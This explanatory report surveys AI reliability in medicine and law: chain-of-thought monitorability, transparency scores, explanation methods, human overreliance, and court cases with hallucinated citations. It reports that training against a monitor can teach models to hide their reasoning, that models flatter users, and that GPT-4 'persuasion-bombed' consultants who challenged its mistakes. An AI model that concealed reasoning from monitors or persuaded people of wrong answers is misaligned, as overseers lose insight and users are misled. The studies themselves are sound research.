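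The chain of thought may also leave out something that influenced the answer, as it did with the cues that Turpin and colleagues planted. According to Xin, Hase and Potts (2026) found that larger models' chains of thought are not more faithful without special training. *Lie to Me* found that, across 12 open reasoning models, training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model acknowledged a hint.

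*MonitorBench* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more capable models tended to be less monitorable in its tests, though monitorability was higher when the important factor shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer. This supports the idea that people can learn more from a chain of thought when the model needs it. OpenAI has also reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

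All the models in the box experiment had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Qwen3 ran with its separate reasoning mode off. The experiment is good evidence that a model can't hide a long calculation it can't do internally, but much weaker evidence about frontier models, which may be able to do far longer calculations internally.

### Monitorability and capability during training

Comparing different models can't show whether capability itself changes monitorability, because their developers also trained them differently. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They mainly planted hints in questions and had a second model read the chain of thought to judge whether the hint had influenced the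 answer. Their score is

monitorability = share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores zero, because it clears none.

| Training data | Gain by the best point in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
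| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability usually rose early in training and then levelled off, although the training did not reward it. The early gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they compare the starting score with the best of several noisy scores, which would tend to be higher even if nothing had changed. The differences between kinds of training are harder to dismiss. Instruction training, which teaches a model to respect stated constraints, brought the largest early gain, even though capability generally rose with the other kinds of training and not with this one. Adding it after other training also helped. The smaller model's best score was 0.42 without instruction training and 0.57 when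 it came at the end.

The correlation between capability and monitorability was weak, and its sign varied. For mathematics, it was positive in the smaller model and negative in the larger one. Xiong and colleagues also found that allowing longer reasoning during training could improve performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. These results are consistent with reliability and capability being separate properties. However, 800 training steps in two small models cover a tiny range of capability compared with several generations of frontier models, so the relationship could be stronger over that larger range.

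Harder test questions consistently had lower monitorability, which is difficult to reconcile with Xin's explanation because models should need their written steps more on those questions. The hint may be the reason, since a model that can't solve a hard problem can take the suggested answer, and its long attempt at a solution may obscure where the answer came from. Xiong and colleagues also attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, not to answers depending more on the reasoning. A hospital would therefore need separate tests for whether a model uses its written steps and whether it discloses other influences.

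Developers can also reduce monitorability by accident. Both papers cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model to produce reasoning that satisfies a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect. A developer who penalises every suspicious sentence may remove those sentences from the chain of thought without changing the model's behaviour.

### What developers disclose

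*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they publish about their main models. Its indicators cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. One indicator requires a company that trained on licensed data to name its five main sources. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered information about the other six themselves, using AI agents to help search. They then sent questions and draft findings to companies to clarify their practices.

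The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025.

| Companies | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

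The fall in the average overstates how much information companies withdrew. In 2025, the researchers changed the indicators, adding new ones on topics such as data acquisition, and scored several companies for the first time. All 14 companies in the 2024 index had also submitted reports, and companies that do so score considerably higher. But companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 one, even though it remained among the most transparent companies.

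Capability doesn't explain these scores well. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, among other models. All three companies compete at the frontier, but OpenAI and Anthropic were in the middle group and xAI was at the bottom, level with Midjourney, which makes images. The companies' customers seem to matter more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that developers selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as other developers for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may ask for this information before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much priority each company gives it, and they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most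 opaque subjects.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. Kapoor, one of the index's authors, argues for judging models by performance. The lack of disclosure weakens that argument, at least when the evidence comes from public benchmarks, because a model may have seen the questions before. A hospital can partly avoid the problem by testing a model on its own unpublished cases.

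Companies that publish a model's parameters may disclose little else. The scores for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all based on models with open parameters, averaged only 30.

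## Do explanations help people catch the errors that remain?

A hospital that can't inspect a model's parameters can still show its doctors an explanation with each answer. In most experiments, such explanations make people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendation but little better at noticing when it is wrong. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This reduces the benefit of a more accurate model, though in the best-known experiment the effect fell far short of cancelling that benefit.

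### How LIME and SHAP assign credit

LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc methods, explain a single prediction by dividing the credit for it among the inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and then fits a simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. The fit minimises

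Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f is the original model, g is the simpler one, and copies close to the original input get more weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts the economist Lloyd Shapley's rule for sharing a team's winnings among its members. In its simplest form, SHAP starts from a reference patient, swaps in the real patient's details one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes with each swap. Each detail's credit is its average effect over every possible order of swaps.

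Suppose a model predicts the risk of serious bleeding by multiplying 2% by an age factor and a kidney factor. The age factor rises from 1 at age 60 to 4 at age 80 and then stays at 4. The kidney factor is 1 for healthy kidneys and 2 for this patient's. She is 90, so her predicted risk is 2% × 4 × 2, or 16%. (The model is invented.)

A healthy 60-year-old has a 2% risk. Changing the age raises the risk by 6 points if done first (from 2% to 8%) and by 12 points if done after changing the kidneys (from 4% to 16%), so age gets the average, 9 points of credit. The kidneys add 2 or 8 points, depending on the order, so they get 5. The credits add up to the 14-point difference between the two patients.

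| Method | Credit to age | Credit to kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a healthy 60-year-old | 9 points | 5 points |
| SHAP, compared with a healthy 80-year-old | 0 | 8 points |
| LIME, using copies aged 85 to 95 | 0 | 8 points per unit of the kidney factor |

LIME gives age no weight here because a few years more or less make no difference at 90. All the rows are correct. The first shows why this patient is at greater risk than a healthy 60-year-old, and the last shows which small changes would alter the prediction for her. A doctor who sees only "main factor: kidneys" can't tell which kind of explanation the software has produced.

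LIME's explanations also depend on other settings. If its copies ranged from 50 to 100 years old, the fitted line would slope upwards and the explanation would again give weight to age. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Hepburn, 2019) treats LIME as one of a family of methods with interchangeable parts, and each choice of part affects what the explanation can do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the simpler model can imitate either the predicted probabilities or their log-odds, and that coefficients for log-odds no longer describe changes in the prediction itself.

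*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on eight predictive models and four real datasets. The methods often disagreed, and their users had no principled way to choose between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't make an explanation right for the user's question. For example, the last two rows of the table both indicate that age doesn't matter, which would badly mislead a doctor comparing this patient with a 60-year-old.

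### Whether high-stakes decisions need explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. If an explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, people don't know which cases to trust. She denies that using readable models usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. For example, on data from Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

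Her argument is strongest for a task like dosing, where a hospital could replace the chatbot with a rule based on age, weight and kidney function. It is weaker for open-ended language tasks, because nobody has a points table that can summarise a patient's history. Readable models can also make errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

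The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on these drugs because trials have tested them. London thinks AI systems should likewise be shown to be accurate and reliable at a specific task, and that their use for anything else should be limited.

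The usual reply is a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Models trained on hospital records had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A black box with this flaw could pass a test on past records and then recommend sending those patients home. Caruana's team could see the flaw because one of their models was readable. London can answer that a proper trial, which tests a system as doctors will use it, should expose the flaw, though the trial might harm patients. His comparison also fits a single-purpose diagnostic tool better than a chatbot, because people use chatbots for thousands of untested tasks and developers may replace them within months.

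In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue more narrowly that explanations can help developers audit a system, but that current methods can't justify a decision about one patient. A heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model detected there. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the model detected whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous testing on varied groups of patients instead.

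But testing measures a model's average accuracy, and a doctor needs to know whether the model is wrong about her patient. Knowing that it is right 95% of the time gives her no reason to check one answer more carefully than another. A good explanation could, so Ghassemi and colleagues' case depends on whether explanations do so in practice.

### What happens when people see explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with an AI system about as accurate as the people it was helping. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

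Earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the AI was more accurate than both people alone and people working with the AI. People can then score higher just by agreeing with the AI more often, so higher accuracy doesn't show that explanations help them spot mistakes unless the experiment also includes many cases in which the AI is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included such cases in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US clinicians written descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without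 AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models often highlighted regions that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which could have alerted an attentive reader that something was wrong. But they recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and the 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it shows that the heat maps did not protect reliably against the models' errors.

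A chatbot's explanation is usually more generated text, which may not report how the model reached its answer. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the original wording left out information the model already had about how likely its answers were to be right.

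In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 308 people. Explanations again made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on the incorrect ones when the answer came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check.

The effort needed to check an AI's answer may explain much of the difference between experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A route drawn through a maze is quick to check, but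 a doctor given a paragraph about a patient's kidneys still has to find and read the guideline.

Designers can make an AI's output easier to check or make the check harder to skip. Fortune (2024) describes an experiment by Accenture and MIT that highlighted possible errors in AI output. Heavy highlighting helped people find errors and omissions but slowed them down, and a moderate amount best balanced accuracy and speed. The dosing system could display the relevant row of the guideline's table next to its answer. In the invented case, the doctor would then have seen at once that the standard dose was for patients with healthy kidneys.

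### Models that flatter and models that argue

People judge an answer by more than its reasons. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on advice about personal conflicts. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two chatbots, one of which tended to take their side.

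In all three experiments, people who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live chats, their belief that they were right was about 25% higher than in the other group, and their willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower. They still trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint (2025), which covered two of the experiments, participants also rated its responses 9% higher in quality.

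The participants had little chance of correcting for the flattery because they didn't recognise it. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they rated the flattering and non-flattering models equally objective. The flattering models seldom told users outright that they were right and tended to support them in neutral, academic language. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

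The experiments show that trust can rise while judgement gets worse, so high user ratings are poor evidence that a model's explanations work. But the experiments used personal conflicts, which have no correct answer to check against, and measured what people said they would do. They don't show that flattery makes doctors accept wrong doses.

Asking the model to defend its answer isn't a dependable check either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and met with "persuasion bombing". The underlying paper is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, explains that 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate GPT-4's output while deciding which of a fictitious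 company's clothing brands deserved investment. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which probably includes those who never challenged the model.)

The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. Its replies to further questions contained apologies and flattery, but the conclusion stayed the same. A user could easily mistake the apologies for a correction.

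Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. Both are fair points, and a list of tactics doesn't by itself show that the tactics changed anyone's recommendation. A model should stand by a right answer, but a user learns nothing from a firm defence if the model defends wrong answers in the same way. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat and using a separate model as a critic, though the two models may make the same mistakes.

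Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reports a study of more than 750 consultants in which GPT-4 improved their work on many tasks. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach a correct solution.

### When nobody has to answer for the check

People can also miss errors because they don't look. Axios, citing a March 2026 paper, reports that service workers skipped checks mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. The paper appears to be *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), which more specifically attributes the skipped checks to a lack of accountability, meaning that employees didn't expect to have to justify what they had approved.

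Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two were wrong. One claimed the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order, although the instructions limited it to orders over $50. Some participants had to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager. Others had to do only a basic check, and no manager would see the result.

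People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting a false post about opening hours by 75% and one about shipping by 60%. Complacency had no clear effect on whether people accepted accurate posts. A second experiment found the same pattern among 160 people who worked in retail, and their years of experience made no significant difference. In a later experiment about a customer's refund, low accountability had its strongest effect when the procedure was complicated and participants had other urgent work, conditions that are common on a hospital ward.

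The effects are smaller than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, feeling one point less accountable raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 17% through complacency. For the shipping claim, the part of accountability's effect that didn't run through complacency went in the opposite direction, though not significantly, so the overall effect may have been close to zero. Le and Kunz measured complacency rather than manipulating it, so something else could explain part of its link with mistakes.

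Kunz and Le's practical advice is still sensible. In a summary of the research, they recommend giving one named person responsibility for checking AI output, because people on a team tend to assume that someone else will do it. They also found that holding people responsible for results worked better than holding them responsible for following a procedure, which they can do without really looking. But managers can't assign the check if they don't know that workers are using AI. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

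### Whether rarer errors do more harm

Axios warns that people may stop checking AI altogether if it is right often enough. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the same concern about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens.

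Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured a version of this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen bags. The researchers varied how many of the images contained a tool.

| Images containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 |
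| 1% | 30% | 0.3 |

When tools were rare, people gave up searching sooner and missed a much larger share of them. This supports what had seemed the most speculative step in the argument, that people look less carefully when they seldom find anything. But the number missed per 100 images (last column) fell almost twelvefold, because tools became 50 times rarer while the share missed rose only 4.3-fold.

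In the formula for expected harm, escaped errors per use are p × u, the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. Lower vigilance cancels a lower error rate only if u rises by at least as large a factor as p falls. That couldn't have happened in this experiment, because even if the volunteers had missed every tool at the lowest frequency, they would have missed 1 per 100 images, still fewer than 3.5.

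Worse checking is most likely to cancel out a gain in accuracy where people check well today and the new model is only slightly more accurate, because people can't miss more than 100% of errors. For example, if the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but doctors who used to miss 20% of errors now miss 60%, the errors they miss rise from 0.4 to 0.6 per 100 answers.

The invented hospital group is a closer case. Its error rate fell fivefold while severity doubled, so harm per use would have stayed level if the share of errors that escaped had risen from 20% to 50%. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the share of targets missed rose 2.3 times when the frequency of targets fell fivefold, from 50% to 10%. The same increase would raise the hospital's share from 20% to 46%, and harm per use would fall slightly. The example assumed a rise to 60%, which is a sharper loss of vigilance than these volunteers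 showed.

People could do worse at checking an AI system's answers than they did at finding tools in the experiment. The tools were just as easy to see when they were rare, but a better model's remaining errors are often subtler than the ones it no longer makes. If rarity and subtlety each doubled the share of errors people miss, that share would quadruple, and a model would have to make a quarter as many errors to keep the number missed the same. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has this problem in mind when he tells Axios that people don't feel better on hearing that most of an iceberg is under water.

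More serious decisions could also outweigh the gain, though in the search experiment severity would have had to rise almost twelvefold. How volunteers search for tools is also an imperfect guide to how doctors read text, because doctors have the patient in front of them and more reason to care.

Airports partly remedy this with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images, so that staff see threats often enough to keep looking. A hospital that planted known mistakes to measure how well its doctors check would get the same benefit. If planted errors raised the apparent error rate from 1% to 10%, and doctors responded as the volunteers did, they would miss 16% of the real errors instead of 30%. But the doctors would have more to read, and the hospital would have to remove every planted mistake before it reached a patient.

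### Loss of skill

A doctor can look carefully and still miss an error if she no longer knows what to look for. Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose skills they don't use, but need more skill than usual when they take over from a failing machine. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a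 growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

That is about one detection in five, a large loss for three months. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't a randomised trial, however, and once the doctors could choose when to use AI, they may have examined different kinds of patients without it. The detection rate with AI was about 25%, also below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something besides lost skill may have changed.

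If the loss of skill is real, it may be slower to reverse than a loss of vigilance. People may start checking carefully again once errors become common, but a lost skill takes time to recover, and people need it most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Trainees may never acquire the skill. Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of the notes generally held up, but 21% of the students thought the tool might make them worse at learning to write good notes.

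Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether their skills were slipping. Patients in those examinations would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, so a hospital would need to know how large that benefit is before deciding how many examinations to do without it.

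## Are the failures in high-stakes use becoming more severe?

A report that AI failures are rising could mean that the total is growing, that a larger share of uses go wrong, or that each failure does more harm (greater severity). The total has clearly risen since 2023. Failures per use are much harder to measure, and most of the evidence on severity covers a single point in time, so it can't show a trend.

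### Counting invented citations in court

The most detailed counts of failures come from courts because judges publish their decisions. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually an invented citation. The database also includes a few decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

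The list held 149 cases worldwide in early June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025) and 1,545 a year later, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a note on a personal blog. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026. A secondary report of 1,598 US cases that month, up from about 200 a year earlier, therefore seems to present worldwide totals as American ones. The earlier figure also fits the worldwide list, which had 212 cases in July 2025 according to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Jones, 2025), a message to a mailing list. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

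The tenfold rise in a year exaggerates how quickly the problem grew, because in June 2025 Charlotin had been collecting cases for only two months and was still finding old ones. Counting cases by year gives a better idea. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, so the pace roughly doubled.

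Since then, the number of cases may have started to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's worldwide figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

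Late discovery could explain part of the decline. Robert gives a total of 2,334 cases. The quarterly figures account for 1,390 of them, which leaves 944 from before 2026. According to freeCodeCamp, the list had only about 700 cases in January, so Charlotin has probably added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way. The third quarter would match the first if it gained another 86 cases and the first gained none.

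A British list of cases involving AI-hallucinated citations was still growing quickly in the autumn, from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 less than eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee, a barrister, writes that he had expected the technology to have largely solved the problem by now. His list doesn't directly contradict Charlotin's figures, because it includes suspected and disputed cases and tracks when he added each case rather than when someone filed the false citation.

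### Why the count is not an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires the number of court filings that people wrote with AI, which nobody knows. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That share rose by a fifth while cases doubled, but this doesn't show that AI is failing more often per use, because the share of associates who use AI doesn't measure how many filings people write with it.

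But the survey measures how many people use AI, not how often, and someone who used it for one memo last year might use it for every filing this year. Because the respondents were law students, the survey is also weak evidence of how many people without lawyers have started to write their own filings with a chatbot. Yet of the 1,492 US cases in October, Vaquill counted 885 in which the person responsible had no lawyer and 587 that involved a lawyer.

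The number of cases also depends on how hard people look for them. If courts checked twice as many citations this year as last year, they would catch about twice as many false ones even if the filings were no worse. The Florida Supreme Court now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, all of which can improve. Different searches give different totals. In early June 2026, when Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, the legal database Lexis had attached warnings to 889 and Westlaw to 797. As the UNC Law Library points out, all three totals include only cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

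Users' behaviour can raise or lower the number of cases even if models invent citations just as often. A lawyer who has read about the fines may check every citation and remove the invented ones before a judge sees them. Another may trust a newer model and stop checking.

The cases are also hard to connect to particular models. In 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Charlotin's database records the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Courts name ChatGPT most often, but it is very widely used, and the name has covered many different models since 2022. Even a perfect count of false citations in 2026 would mix the errors of the newest models with those of older and cheaper ones.

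Researchers can come closer to measuring a rate in scientific papers, because they can count all the papers as well as the faulty ones. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) describes a study in which a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references from 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, computing and related fields. The share of papers with a suspicious reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspicious references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

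*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. It also finds that preprint moderation and journals' publication processes caught only a fraction of such errors.

Topaz's study calculates its rate across all papers, including those written without AI. That rate rose 3.7-fold, so if the share of authors who relied on AI for references grew more than that, the rate per AI-assisted paper fell. This would fit Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that Topaz thinks the increase in papers is probably due to wider use of language models, including older ones. If so, readers are encountering more invented references even though models have improved.

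### Tests of models and legal tools

A controlled test avoids most of these problems by giving different models the same work. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the reference number belonged to a different case.

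Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also put more citations in each document. The table shows how this raises the chance that a document contains at least one false citation, assuming that each citation has the same independent chance of being false.

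| Model | Hallucinated citations | Chance of at least one in 5 citations | Chance of at least one in 20 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 29% | 74% |

A GPT-5.1 document with 20 citations is about as likely to contain a false one as a GPT-3.5 document with five. False citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower all these chances. Newer models also cite lesser-known cases, which take longer to verify. The test shows that progress on this error hasn't been steady, but it doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that models have improved in 2026, because it stops at the end of 2025 and covers only free models from one company.

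AI can help with the checking. In a separate test on excerpts with planted errors, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search legal databases. But its overall score implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were faulty, so a clerk would have to check many false alarms. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the cases cited for something they don't support, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

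Specialised legal tools search a database before they answer, which should prevent most fabrications. *Hallucination-Free?* tested three of them in 2024 on more than 200 questions and found they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

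People still quote these figures as if they described current products. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study very good but outdated, and says both legal tools and general models are now much better, though they still hallucinate. It also found that several vendors had quietly dropped earlier promises. LexisNexis, for example, retitled a post about "hallucination-free" citations to call them "trustworthy" instead.

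A newer test doesn't show how much the tools have improved. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US research questions in October 2025. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext (2025), and were more accurate than the lawyers. But Vals AI used a different scoring method, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tested none of the three tools that hallucinated in 2024.

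### Whether the legal errors are getting worse

Invented cases are the easiest legal errors to expose, so if they become less common, subtler errors could make up a larger share of those that remain. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in Charlotin's database, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. These figures cover only errors that courts noticed, so the true share of misdescriptions is probably higher.

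Lawyers seem to have begun to worry more about such errors. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports the fall in cases and a legal scholar's warning that the risks of AI in litigation now extend beyond hallucinations. But a single breakdown of error types can't show whether the mix has changed.

Fines are a poor guide to severity. The median recorded amount in US cases involving lawyers is $3,000, less than the $5,000 a New York judge imposed in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case. The largest is $110,204, and these amounts include the other side's legal fees. Several courts have also said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake promptly. A fine partly reflects what the lawyer did after the mistake, and it doesn't show what happened to the client.

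Some recent errors have occurred in higher-stakes settings. A British state prosecutor cited an invented case in a High Court hearing about whether to prosecute a child. According to Head Topics' *CPS Prosecutor Cites Fictitious AI Case in High Court Rape Trial*, the judges found her explanation unsatisfactory but accepted that the mistake did not affect the outcome. In terms of the formula, the prosecutor's own check missed the error, but the court caught it before it did more serious harm.

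An error in a judge's order is more serious because an order takes effect unless someone challenges it. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of a law, and attributed statements to people who don't exist. A clerk had used an AI tool. The judge called the errors clerical, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a later injunction in the case and reassigned it to another judge. A state judge in Oklahoma has also admitted issuing an order with two invented citations.

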